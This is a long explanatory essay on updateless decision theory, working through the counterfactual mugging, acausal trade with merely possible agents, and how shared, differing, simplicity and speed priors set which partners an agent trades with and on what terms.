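# How the choice of prior decides which merely possible agents an updateless agent trades with

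## Updateless agents, priors and trade without contact

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice on which an agent follows the plan that would have been best before it observed anything. On most theories, an agent learns first and then chooses. An updateless agent keeps to its plan even when its observations have ruled out the possibilities that made the plan attractive, so it can give up something of value for the sake of agents that it knows do not exist. Which of these agents it gives things up for, and how much, depends on its prior, the probabilities it held at the start.

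The theory comes from LessWrong, an online forum on rationality. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first described it, a few months after Vladimir Nesov posted the thought experiment that is still the standard test case.

### Worlds, priors and policies

A possible world is one complete way things could be, past and future included. A prior gives every possible world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An ordinary reasoner conditions on what it observes, which means it sets the weight of every world that doesn't fit the observation to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again. For example, if it starts with 0.2 on each of five worlds and then sees something that happens in only two of them, it ends up with 0.5 on each of those two and 0 on the rest.

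An updateful agent conditions on what it has seen, then takes the act with the highest expected value under its new probabilities. The two best-known decision theories both describe updateful agents. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for.

An updateless agent skips the conditioning. It compares policies, where a policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each observation it might make. Write P(w) for the prior weight of world w, and U(p, w) for how well things turn out in w if the agent follows policy p. The value of a policy is then

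V(p) = Σ P(w) × U(p, w), summed over all worlds w,

and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. Observations still matter, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. They just never change P(w). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, makes the order of work explicit: the agent does the whole calculation without looking at any input, and when an input arrives it only looks up what the winning policy prescribes.

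Dai's first version used the prior to choose single acts, and he later changed it to choose whole policies. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows why with an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulated copy of it, shown the other face, would have chosen differently. An agent that picks one act at a time can settle on $10 if its prior leads it to expect its copy to choose $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses to take $20 whichever face it sees, because that policy pays the most.

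### The counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a being that predicts people correctly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of the game when Omega appears, explains the rules and reports that the coin landed tails. The agent must then decide whether to pay the $100.

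Let q be the prior weight of heads. A policy of refusing is worth nothing in either world. A policy of paying is worth $10,000 in the heads world and costs $100 in the tails world, so its value is

10,000q − 100(1 − q).

This is positive when q exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. An updateful agent that has seen tails gives the heads world zero weight, so it counts paying as a loss of $100 and refuses.

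Two updateless agents who have both watched the coin land tails, and who agree about everything that has happened, can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If one gave heads a prior probability of 2%, the policy of paying is worth $102 to it, so it pays. If the other gave heads 0.5%, the same policy is worth -$49.50 to it, so it doesn't pay. Nothing either agent could learn about the actual toss would make them agree on whether to pay.

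This is easy to overlook with a fair coin because everyone assigns it the same probability. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a later LessWrong post, raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation came from. The immediate answer is that Omega said the coin was fair, but for most possible worlds no one announces a probability.

A reader of Nesov's post found a second way in which the prior matters. Suppose there might be a "Nomega", who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Let n be the prior weight of meeting Nomega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950(1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000n, so the agent should pay only if n is below about 0.33. (Another commenter did the same calculation with a reward ten times the payment and got 9/29, about 0.31.) One participant objected that once Omega has turned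 up, the chance of Nomega is close to zero. But this objection relies on updating, which an updateless agent doesn't do. A better reply in the same thread was that worlds with Omega alone deserve far more prior weight than worlds where Nomega is also watching. That may well be right, but it is an argument about which prior the agent should hold.

Many people think that paying is a mistake. Nesov designed the case to be as unfavorable to the payer as possible. The deal happens only once, and the other outcome doesn't occur even in a parallel branch of reality. The agent gives up $100 and gets nothing, and it knows this as it pays. The main argument for paying is consistency. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential agents would both agree to pay if asked early enough but refuse when the moment comes, so they have an incentive to commit in advance. An updateless agent acts as if it had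 already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. A critic can answer that the agent never actually made those commitments.

In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that refuses gets nothing. The original game doesn't guarantee a gain, and an agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 if the coin lands tails.

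### When the prior stops mattering, and when it does not

In most decisions the updateless rule makes no difference. Suppose that what happens in each world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes in that world. Then V(p) splits into separate sums, one for each observation, and each sum depends only on the act that p prescribes after that observation. The updateless agent can therefore maximise each sum on its own. An updateful agent that has made a given observation maximises the same sum for that observation, with every weight divided by the total prior weight of the worlds where the observation is made. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which act is best, so the two agents do the same thing.

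Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. After one red ball, the best policy is to state 4/9, the same answer conditioning would give, although the agent has not conditioned on anything. Dai explains this agreement by modelling worlds as computer programs that call the agent as a subroutine. The agent can safely ignore any program that never presents it with its current observation and whose course does not depend on its output, so it does not need to set that program's weight to zero.

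The mugging breaks the second of those conditions. In the heads world nobody asks the agent for anything, yet its payoff there depends on what it would do after seeing tails. This is an example of cross-world dependence, where the payoff in one possible world depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another. The sum no longer splits, so the prior weight of a world that the agent has ruled out stays in the calculation. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* likewise states that updateful and updateless choice yield identical policies in normal problems but can differ when the payoff depends on how the agent would respond to observations it did not make.

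What an agent does in one possible world can affect its outcome in another even without an announced predictor such as Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game in which Alice would gain by showing her opponent a low card. But if she shows every low card, her opponent can infer that a card she hides is high. What she does in the low-card world therefore determines how well she can keep her secret in the high-card world, and the game is equivalent to the counterfactual mugging.

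### Trade without contact

So far the agent has given something up for its own benefit in another world. An example with two agents in the same world helps show how it might do so for somebody else's benefit. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's choice has any effect on the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defection. But because the programs are identical, it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each.

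The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperating is still prudent against an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. The average payoffs support this, at 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Acausal trade extends this to agents who may have nothing in common. The agents cannot interact, and each does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, the traders need not share goals or resemble each other, and neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. An agent that plans to take the benefit and skip its own part gains nothing, because a good enough predictor foresees this. If the prediction does not track what the agent would do, there is no trade, and the agent has no reason to do its part.

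The partners in such a trade fall into three groups:

- A distant partner exists, and the agent knows that it does, but no signal can pass between them, for instance because they are too far apart for light to cross the gap.
- An uncertain partner may or may not exist, for all the agent can tell.
- A merely possible partner does not exist in the actual world. The agent knows this, yet its prior gives weight to worlds in which the partner does exist.

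An updateful agent that accepts the reasoning about identical programs can trade with distant and uncertain partners, because it still gives them some probability of existing. In LessWrong's entry, the agent does favours for possible partners in proportion to that probability. For a merely possible partner the probability is zero, so an updateful agent does it no favours. An updateless agent uses the partner's prior weight, which observations don't change. Suppose a partner in a world the agent has ruled out would make something the agent values if it predicted that the agent would do the same for it in this world. This is the same cross-world dependence as in the mugging, with the partner's work replacing Omega's $10,000. Whether the deal is worth making, and on what terms, depends on how much weight each side gives to the other's world.

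A reader of the essay *Counterfactual trade* objected that a partner from a counterfactual scenario is a figment of the agent's imagination. The author replied that an agent might care about people in counterfactual worlds for their own sake, which seems at least plausible on some views of a large multiverse, or might trade with them for instrumental reasons. The updateless rule supplies an instrumental reason. The agent gives to the figment because a policy of giving scores better by its prior, and it need not believe that the figment is in any sense real. The objection still has force against the rule itself, and it is essentially the same as the complaint about paying Omega.

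Merely possible partners cannot tell an agent anything about themselves. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who wrote a series of posts on acausal trade, points out in *Acausal trade* that the traders know nothing about each other beyond a statistical picture of what kinds of agent there might be. Astronomy or biology could improve that picture when the partner is distant but in the same universe, but not when the partner is merely possible, because the agent then relies on weights that it fixed before it knew any astronomy.

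In another post in the series, Armstrong considers the most sweeping version of the idea, a "pre-existence" deal. Every agent would abide by one idealised agreement among all possible agents, without updating even on its own existence. The weights in that agreement would come from a universal prior, which covers everything a computer program can produce. Armstrong finds the arguments for such a deal superficially similar to those for updateless choice.

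*Embedded Agency* notes that the updateless approach only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, as it can when its prior already contains all the possibilities. An agent gives no weight to a partner that its prior leaves out, so it will never do anything for that partner's sake.

Nate Soares gives an example in which the prior determines whether an updateless agent cooperates. The agent is about to play a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. If the rock were the only possible opponent, the agent should defect, because the rock's move does not depend on anything. Suppose instead that the agent's prior gave a 10% chance of such a rock and a 90% chance of a conditional cooperator, which cooperates only with players who would cooperate both with it and with the rock. With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein, a policy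 of cooperating with everyone is worth 2. A policy of defecting against rocks earns 3 when the opponent is a rock, but it makes every conditional cooperator defect, which leaves the agent with 1 at best, for an average of 1.2. So the updateless agent cooperates with the rock, even though it knows that no conditional cooperator is there. Cooperating with everyone remains the better policy as long as rocks make up less than half of the prior. At 60% rocks, defecting against them is worth 2.2, so the agent defects against the same rock.

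## How a prior admits a possible partner and sets the terms of the deal

A prior admits possible agents as trading partners by giving them some weight. It also sets the terms of the trade, because a partner with little weight has little to offer in expectation and so can ask for little in return.

### What it takes to be a partner

Suppose exactly one of two possible agents, A and B, exists. A is updateless and observes that it exists, so any trade with B would be with a merely possible agent.

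For a trade to happen, B's prior must also give some weight to A's world. If B's prior leaves A out, B sees no benefit in anything A might do, so B's policy is to do nothing for A. A predicts this and has no reason to do anything for B. An agent can therefore give substantial weight to many kinds of partners and still find few of them willing to trade, if most of their priors treat agents like it as extremely rare.

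A also has to care about B's world, which doesn't contain A. In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the same agent exists on heads to collect the $10,000. B has nothing to offer if A wants only its own comfort, but if A wants gardens to exist regardless of who uses them, B can plant some.

The two sets of values have to be compatible too. Suppose A likes staples and B likes green objects. A loses almost nothing by painting its staples green, and B can make some of its green objects staple-shaped, so both can gain a lot. If B instead cares about the average quality of the objects in existence, A can do very little for it, since extra objects may even lower the average.

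Even when all of this holds, the deal may not happen. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong discussion, describes acausal trade as a way of widening coordination, and points out that choosing policies updatelessly makes good use of existing coordination but doesn't create it between agents that had never considered each other. The calculations below assume that each side can predict the other well enough, and cover only how the prior then affects the deal.

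### Armstrong's waiting souls and existing souls

In a 2017 post of the *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong works out how much two agents would do for each other under different assumptions about whose interests count. Agent A exists with probability P(A) and wants to maximise a quantity u. Agent B exists with probability P(B) and wants to maximise a quantity v. Both exist with probability P(A and B). The formulas below are reconstructed from his prose.

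In the "waiting souls" model, each utility function has a disembodied representative, and the representatives negotiate before the universe begins, when nobody knows who will exist. Armstrong likens this to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device for choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. The simplest deal would be for everyone to maximise u + v. The trouble is that as B's probability falls towards zero, B keeps its full claim all the way down and then loses it at a stroke. So Armstrong prefers a sum in which each utility function counts in proportion to its owner's probability:

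P(A) × u + P(B) × v.

If A exists and can raise v by one unit by giving up c units of u, the sum changes by P(B) − P(A) × c, so A should do it as long as c is below P(B)/P(A). By the same reasoning, B should raise u as long as it gives up less than P(A)/P(B) units of v for each unit of u. These limits are the same whether or not A and B could ever exist together. If A has a probability of 0.5 and B has 0.1, A will give up as much as 0.2 units of u for one unit of v, and B will give up as much as 5 units of v for one unit of u.

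In the "existing souls" model, a utility function counts only in worlds where its owner exists at some point. The agents maximise

I(A) × u + I(B) × v,

where I(A) is 1 if A exists and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for B. A knows that it exists, so it counts its own utility in full and discounts B's by the chance that B exists given that A does, which is P(A and B)/P(A). A helps B until the marginal cost reaches that figure. If the two cannot both exist, the figure is zero and A does nothing for B.

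Armstrong also mentions a hybrid that counts only existing agents but still weights each by its prior probability. The table shows the most each agent will give up, in units of its own utility, to raise the other's utility by one unit when P(A) is 0.5 and P(B) is 0.1.

| Model | A pays, if existence is independent | B pays, if existence is independent | If they cannot both exist |
|---|---|---|---|
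| Waiting souls | 0.2 | 5 | A pays 0.2, B pays 5 |
| Existing souls | 0.1 | 0.5 | Neither pays |
| Hybrid | 0.02 | 2.5 | Neither pays |

The agent more likely to exist, here A, does better under the hybrid than under the existing-souls model. But only the waiting-souls model allows trade with merely possible partners. Existing souls refuse such trades partly because they update, but an updateless agent would also refuse if its utility counted only in worlds that contain it, because anything B did for it would happen in a world where its utility doesn't count.

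The two main models also give different results when all agents become less likely to exist. Suppose A and B each exist with probability q, independently, and an agent that has already given x units of help loses x utility for each further unit. Waiting souls with equal probabilities help until this marginal loss reaches 1, so each gives 1 unit and loses 0.5 in total, whatever q is. Existing souls stop when the marginal loss reaches q. Each gives q units, loses q²/2, and expects q² back, because the partner exists with probability q and gives q if it does. The net gain is q²/2, so halving q cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because an agent expects fewer partners and each of them gives less.

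Waiting souls avoid the double decrease, but they can end up in deals that look bad to an agent that knows it exists. At q = 0.4, such an agent gives up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.4. Armstrong considers agents that look at who is, or might be, in a network and join only if they gain from it. These agents would refuse this deal, and each refusal makes the network less attractive to the rest.

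Another post in the *Acausal trade* series applies this point to all deals made before existence. Armstrong accepts the case for committing in advance to pay Omega, but an agent can't commit to anything before it exists. He imagines Omega telling someone that they had a 50-50 chance of being born with radically different and stupid values. Serving those other values would be a pure loss from the first moment of that person's life, so insurance against never existing "always arrives too late". Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone had simulated both possible agents beforehand, the simulations could have benefited from a deal, and so might an agent that can't tell whether it is a simulation. Complying would also benefit the agent if a large network were committed to enforcing the agreement. And if the other worlds are real and the agent cares about them, Armstrong regards the deal as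 ordinary acausal trade.

A defender of the updateless rule can reply that "too late" assumes the agent updates on its own existence, whereas an updateless agent treats learning that it exists the same way as learning that the coin landed tails. This won't persuade Armstrong, who thinks that an agent first hearing of the mugging after tails has no profit motive to pay either. He adds that an agent that declines such deals would never have a reason to change its mind, and that humans needn't build agents that accept them. That seems right, but an agent that already accepts them has no reason to change its mind either, because by its prior, accepting is still the better policy. The objection is therefore a good reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent, once built, is making a mistake by its own standards.

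### The terms under a shared prior

Armstrong's weighted sum is one way to set what the parties owe each other, but two agents might not accept it if each insisted on expecting to gain under its own prior. The derivation below is an illustration under the simplest assumptions.

Exactly one of two agents, A and B, exists. Both are updateless and use the same prior, in which P(A) + P(B) = 1. If A exists, it gives up a units for B's sake. If B exists, it gives up b units for A's sake. Each unit given up is worth g units to the other agent, so g measures how well their values fit together.

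For A, the deal costs a in A's world and brings in g × b in B's world. A gains if

P(B) × g × b > P(A) × a.

For B it is the other way round, and B gains if

P(A) × g × a > P(B) × b.

The two conditions limit b/a, the number of units B gives for each unit from A. This ratio must be more than P(A)/P(B) divided by g for A to gain, and less than P(A)/P(B) multiplied by g for B to gain. Some ratio meets both conditions exactly when g is greater than 1, meaning that the receiver gains more from help than the giver loses by providing it. In that case, any shared prior that gives both worlds some weight allows a deal, and the choice of prior only decides where the range of acceptable ratios lies.

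With g = 3 and even odds, B has to give between 1/3 of a unit and 3 units for each unit from A. If the prior gives A's world 0.9 and B's world 0.1, B has to give between 3 and 27. Splitting the gain equally puts b/a at exactly P(A)/P(B), which is 9 here. B then works nine times as hard in its world as A does in A's, because A expects to be paid only one time in ten. (An equal split assumes that one can compare A's units with B's, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that.)

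The discussion under *Counterfactual trade* reaches a similar conclusion informally. People who find a counterfactual hard to construct will be less confident that they have partners in it, so they will probably trade only if the reward is larger relative to what they give up.

### What limited resources do to an unlikely partner

So far B can make up for its low weight by giving more, but this only works until B runs out of resources. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources in total. Then A would give up at most g × P(B)/P(A), because beyond that even all of B's resources wouldn't repay A. The table shows the effect with g = 3.

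| Weight of B's world | Most A would give | A's gift if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (all it has) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |

B gets something at any weight above zero, but it gets less as the weight falls, and at one in a million it gets almost nothing. In practice, then, a very small weight may have the same effect as a zero weight for a single partner with ordinary resources.

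An unlikely partner can still influence the deal in two ways. What B can ask for depends on its weight multiplied by its resources, so a partner with a hundredth of the weight and a hundred times the resources can ask for as much. Partners who want the same thing can also pool their weight. If a hundred possible agents each have a weight of 0.001 and all want gardens, A stands to receive as much from them together as from one garden-lover with a weight of 0.1, and one garden in A's world pleases them all. A can therefore do a lot to promote a value that many possible agents share, even if each agent who holds it is unlikely.

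### Who gets the gains

Insisting that both sides gain can mean giving up some of the gains from trade. In a paper on cooperation with civilisations elsewhere in a large universe or multiverse, Caspar Oesterheld argues that to get the full gains, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the collaborators' utility functions. His collaborators are distant but exist. The same conflict between ensuring that each side gains and getting the full gains from trade arises for A and B. The next table compares three rules in another illustrative case, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, g = 3 and one unit of resources each. It shows each side's expected gain under the shared prior, compared with no deal.

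| Rule | A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the gain equally | 0.11 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both maximise u + v | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Waiting souls: both maximise P(A) × u + P(B) × v | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Maximising u + v produces a total gain of 2, five times that of the equal split, but A would do better to stay out. Under the waiting-souls sum, B would do better to stay out. B's values count for a ninth as much as A's, and A can turn one unit of its own into only three of B's, so helping B is never worthwhile for A, while B hands over everything it has. Agents who agreed to the sum before knowing anything might still keep to it, but agents who treat no deal as the fallback would not.

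The shared prior fixes only the range of possible terms, and the parties need some rule of fairness to choose a point within it. Armstrong notes that the many ways to reach a deal give quite different results, especially when the agents have different criteria of fairness. He thinks any extra difficulty of this kind makes the trading network smaller. This could be a serious obstacle for agents who can't talk to each other, since each has to guess which point the other would choose.

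### When the two priors differ

Nothing forces two agents who can never meet to hold the same prior. Let A's odds on A's world be the weight A gives to A's world divided by the weight A gives to B's world. B's odds on A's world are the same ratio calculated from B's prior. The two conditions become:

- A gains if b/a is greater than A's odds divided by g.
- B gains if b/a is less than B's odds multiplied by g.

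Some value of b/a satisfies both only if

g² > (A's odds on A's world) / (B's odds on A's world).

If the priors agree, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition reduces to g > 1, as before. Suppose instead that each agent gives its own world odds of 2 to 1. A's odds on A's world are then 2 and B's are 1/2, so the right-hand side is 4. With g = 3 the left-hand side is 9, and a deal is possible. B has to give between 2/3 and 1.5 units for each unit from A.

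If each agent leans towards its own world by 9 to 1, the right-hand side is 81 and there is no deal. Each thinks it will very likely be the one giving, so A wants at least 3 units from B for each unit it gives, and B will give at most 1/3 of a unit. When both lean by the same factor, they can trade only if that factor is smaller than g. Two agents with green-staple values and a g of 100 could each lean towards their own world by nearly 100 to 1 and still trade, but agents who can barely help each other need almost identical priors.

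Disagreement in the other direction makes trade easier. If each agent thinks the other's world is twice as likely as its own, the right-hand side is 1/4, and a deal exists even with g = 0.6, when every gift loses two-fifths of its value. Each agent accepts because it thinks it is more likely to receive a gift than to give one. This is more a bet than a trade, and it shows that a deal both agents accept need not create any value between them.

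Armstrong counts the question of how such agents could come to share a prior among the unsolved problems with any deal struck before existence. Economists often assume a common prior, and their standard defence of it is the Harsanyi doctrine, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It holds that two agents with the same information and the same training ought to reach the same conclusions. Updateless agents meet the first condition, because before any observation none of them has any information. But agents from different possible worlds have no training in common, and the doctrine doesn't specify which prior they should all reach.

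A also has to know B's prior to tell whether a deal exists. If B existed but was far away, A could try to estimate its actual prior. A merely possible B comes in many versions, each in effect a different partner. A's prior may include one B that leans 2 to 1 towards its own world, another that leans 9 to 1, and many others, each with its own weight. With g = 3, and with A leaning 2 to 1 towards its own world, A can trade with the first B but not with the second, for whom the right-hand side is 18. Disagreement about priors can therefore rule out partners that A's own prior admits, unless the agents first settle on a common distribution of partners, as some have proposed.

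### Trade through an intermediary

If A gives B's world no weight, A's odds on its own world are infinite, and no value of g is large enough for a direct deal. B may still be able to reach A through a third agent, so giving B's world zero weight may not be enough to exclude B.

One version of the counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega will give B $1,000 if the millionth digit of pi is even, provided it predicts that A would pay $1 if the digit is odd. The digit is odd, and A has a proof of this in its memory. B is the agent that would have had a proof that the digit is even. B doesn't exist, Omega doesn't simulate it, and its world is logically impossible. LessWrong's entry on *Acausal trade* allows for such cases by describing counterfactual "impossible possible worlds" as a model for probability distributions. This is reasonable, since an agent that hasn't calculated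 the digit has to give both answers some probability.

B wants A to pay the dollar, but if A goes by its proof, B has nothing to offer it. This changes if there is another agent, C, which hasn't calculated the digit and gives A and B a 50% chance each of existing. Both A and B know that C exists, so B can offer to pay C to represent it in dealings with A.

To illustrate with made-up prices, C promises A $2 if A pays Omega the $1. In return, C expects $100 from B if the digit is even. By C's probabilities, the deal is worth half of $100 minus half of $2, or $49, so C agrees. A also agrees, because it gains $1. If B existed, it would keep $900. Since the digit is odd, C loses $2 and receives nothing. A has done what B wanted without giving B any probability, because A dealt only with C.

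C comes out ahead as long as it gives B a chance of more than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, because A will pay Omega in return for anything over $1, and B can afford to hand over nearly all of its $1,000.

An intermediary can also rescue deals that would fail because of differing priors. Go back to the case where g is 3 and A and B each lean 9 to 1 towards their own world, so that they can't trade directly. Let C exist in both worlds and give them equal weight, and suppose that C's exchanges with each of them also multiply value by 3. If B exists, it gives C 1 unit. If A exists, C gives A 2 units, and A gives up 5 units for B's sake. The gains are as follows:

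- C expects half of 3 from B and gives up half of 2 to A, for a gain of 0.5.
- A receives something worth 6 for a cost of 5, a gain of 1, in a world it knows to be real.
- B gives A's world a weight of 0.1, where it gets something worth 15, and gives its own world 0.9, where it pays 1. Its gain is 0.6.

The calculation doesn't use the weight A's prior gives B's world, so the deal would go through even if that weight were zero.

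Giving a partner zero weight therefore stops an agent from trading with it directly, but the partner's wishes can still influence what the agent does. A designer who wanted to exclude B by setting its weight to zero would also have to consider C and every other agent that gives B some weight and has something A wants. Setting C's weight to zero would be a mistake, because C exists. A could refuse the requests C makes on B's behalf, but it would lose a profitable trade each time and would have to work out which of C's requests those are. An updateful agent can be influenced in the same way, because it has good reason to trade with existing agents who are less well informed.

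C will accept a loss in the actual world only while it remains uncertain about the digit, or if it is updateless itself. If C can easily find out the digit, it may well prefer to do that. In his post on insurance, Armstrong discusses a mugging that depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323, where the agent is uncertain only for the moment it takes to multiply. He thinks the agent should clearly check rather than commit itself based on its original uncertainty. An intermediary like C therefore needs a question that is hard or impossible for it to settle.

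C can be an earlier stage of the same agent, which becomes A or B when it computes the digit. Negotiations are then probably easier, because all three have the same goals. An updateless agent behaves much as if such a C always made its decisions. Although A has the proof, it acts on the terms that its earlier, uncertain self would have agreed with B.

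## Which partners simplicity priors and universal priors favour

The deals described so far depend on how much weight the agent gives each possible world. The most developed proposals for setting these weights come from algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. These proposals give simpler worlds more weight, so an updateless agent that adopts one does most for partners in worlds with short programs.

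### Description length

The description length of a world w, written K(w), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces w. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, pictures the program's output as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film of the whole universe, from beginning to end. A simplicity prior over worlds gives w a weight proportional to

2^(−K(w)).

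Every extra bit halves the weight, so a world whose program is 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much. (K(w) also depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which the programs are written.)

A large world can be simple. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. Everything else, from chemistry to people, emerges from the laws. The program must also record the outcomes of truly random events, which takes one bit for each toss of a fair coin. Two worlds that differ only in one toss therefore get about the same weight, as they should if the coin is fair.

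### Worlds and observers

The best-known universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives weight to streams of data instead of worlds. A stream might be everything that one observer ever sees. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the weight of a data string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x,

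where |p| is the length of p in bits. This is also the probability that a universal computer prints something starting with x when its input is a series of fair coin flips.

A short program for what someone sees usually has to produce a world and then find the observer in it. Hutter estimates that finding a human observer adds about 111 bits to the program for the world. This includes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars there have ever been, 3 bits to pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person among seven billion.

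The bits needed to locate an agent within its world can change who counts as a likely partner. Suppose world V takes 330 bits to describe and each of its inhabitants takes another 111 to locate, while world W takes 400 bits and has a single inhabitant, conspicuous enough to locate with no extra bits. A prior over worlds favours V by a factor of 2^70, but a prior over observations favours W's inhabitant over any one of V's by a factor of 2^41. This is because specifying her observations takes 400 bits, while specifying those of any one inhabitant of V takes 441.

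The difference between the two kinds of prior matters less when a world's inhabitants want the same thing. Suppose world V has N inhabitants who are equally easy to locate, and no bits are used to point at empty space. Locating each inhabitant then takes log₂ N bits, so each gets 1/N of V's weight, and together they get all of it. Both kinds of prior therefore give V's full weight to a value that all its inhabitants share. If only one inhabitant holds a value, a prior over worlds still gives it V's full weight, but a prior over observations gives it only 1/N of that.

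A prior over observations also makes it harder to say what the partners could exchange. A deal with a merely possible partner requires an agent that cares about what happens in a world that doesn't contain it, but a prior over observations describes only streams of data, not worlds. *Law without law* (2017) takes an extreme version of this approach. It postulates only that an observer's own state fixes the chances of what it sees next, and derives from this the appearance of an external world with simple laws. An agent with such a prior could still value what its partner experiences. But if it wants gardens to exist whether or not anyone sees them, it would also need an account of where those gardens are.

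A prior over worlds can fail to rank agents by simplicity. Hutter describes a universe that consists of the counting numbers in binary, written end to end. A tiny program generates this string, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of any finite world. Another short program runs all other programs in turn, so its output contains every computable agent. If that output counts as one world, the prior gives all these agents the same large weight, however complex they are.

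To fix this, Hutter adds the length of the description of the observer's location to the length of the description of the world. Locating a particular world inside the run-everything program takes about as many bits as describing that world directly, so this restores the old ranking. In the counting string, the description of the location is as long as the record it points to. A prior over worlds meant to rank partners by simplicity therefore has to count the length of the location in such cases, or exclude these all-inclusive worlds.

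### Running time

Description length does not depend on how long a program runs. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources. Such a programmer would use the fastest method available and would be less likely to compute universes that require more computation. An observer inside one of these universes should then assign a total probability proportional to 1/n to everything that takes more than n units of computation. Schmidhuber predicts from this that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), and that events that look random, such as radioactive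 decay, must follow a short, fast rule that nobody has found yet. As a reason for ranking trade partners, the argument depends on the assumption that something with limited resources is computing them.

Two hypothetical worlds show how much the penalty can matter. World X takes 400 bits and 2^60 steps to compute, and World Y takes 430 bits and 2^20 steps. The table counts just the shortest program for each world and compares description length with two speed priors. Filan and colleagues propose one that divides 2^(−|p|) by the running time. They also show that Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to dividing 2^(−2|p|) by the running time, so length counts twice.

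| Prior | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Heavier world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length alone | 2^−400 | 2^−430 | X, by 2^30 |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | 2^−460 | 2^−450 | Y, by 2^10 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−860 | 2^−880 | X, by 2^20 |

Suppose an agent in X and an agent in Y share a prior and make a deal that splits the gain equally. If they weight worlds by description length alone, the agent in Y gives about a billion units for each unit it gets from X. If they divide that weight by running time, the agent in X gives 1,024 units for each unit it gets from Y. Under Schmidhuber's version, the agent in Y again gives more than it gets. Neither agent could observe anything in its own world that would settle which terms are right.

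If the two agents use different priors, they may be unable to trade. Suppose the agent in X uses a prior based on length alone and the agent in Y uses Filan and colleagues' prior. The agent in X thinks X is 2^30 times as likely as Y, and the agent in Y thinks Y is 2^10 times as likely as X. By the condition for agents with different priors, they can trade only if a gift is worth more than 2^20 (about a million) times what the giver gives up. If they swap priors, each thinks the other's world is the likelier one, and they will agree to almost any trade.

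Running time also affects how much the inhabitants of a large world can demand, because a partner's claim depends on its weight multiplied by its resources. Suppose one world runs a thousand times longer than another with an equally short program, and its inhabitants have a thousand times the resources. If the prior weights worlds only by program length, they can ask for a thousand times as much. If weight is also inversely proportional to running time, they can ask for only the same amount as the inhabitants of the other world. Filan and colleagues prove that, under their prior, all the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total weight of at most 1/t. So all the worlds that take more than 2^60 steps have a total weight of at most 2^(−60), however many partners they contain.

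### Our own physics

Hutter's guess about the laws of physics implies that the inhabitants of our universe could be very unlikely partners. Even a tenth of the 20,000 bytes he guessed for those laws is 16,000 bits. Whether a 400-bit world can contain agents is an open question, but if it can, a prior based on description length gives that world 2^15,600 times the weight of a world with our laws. An updateless agent in our universe would then spend almost all its resources on partners in very simple worlds, as long as it can serve their values and they can serve its own.

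One way to avoid this is to give weight only to worlds with our physics. These worlds all have the same laws, so the length of the laws no longer matters, and each history is weighted by how probable the laws make it. The possible partners include the people who would have existed if a coin had landed differently or if life had begun on another planet. This range of partners is close to the one Oesterheld considers, except that many of these partners do not exist.

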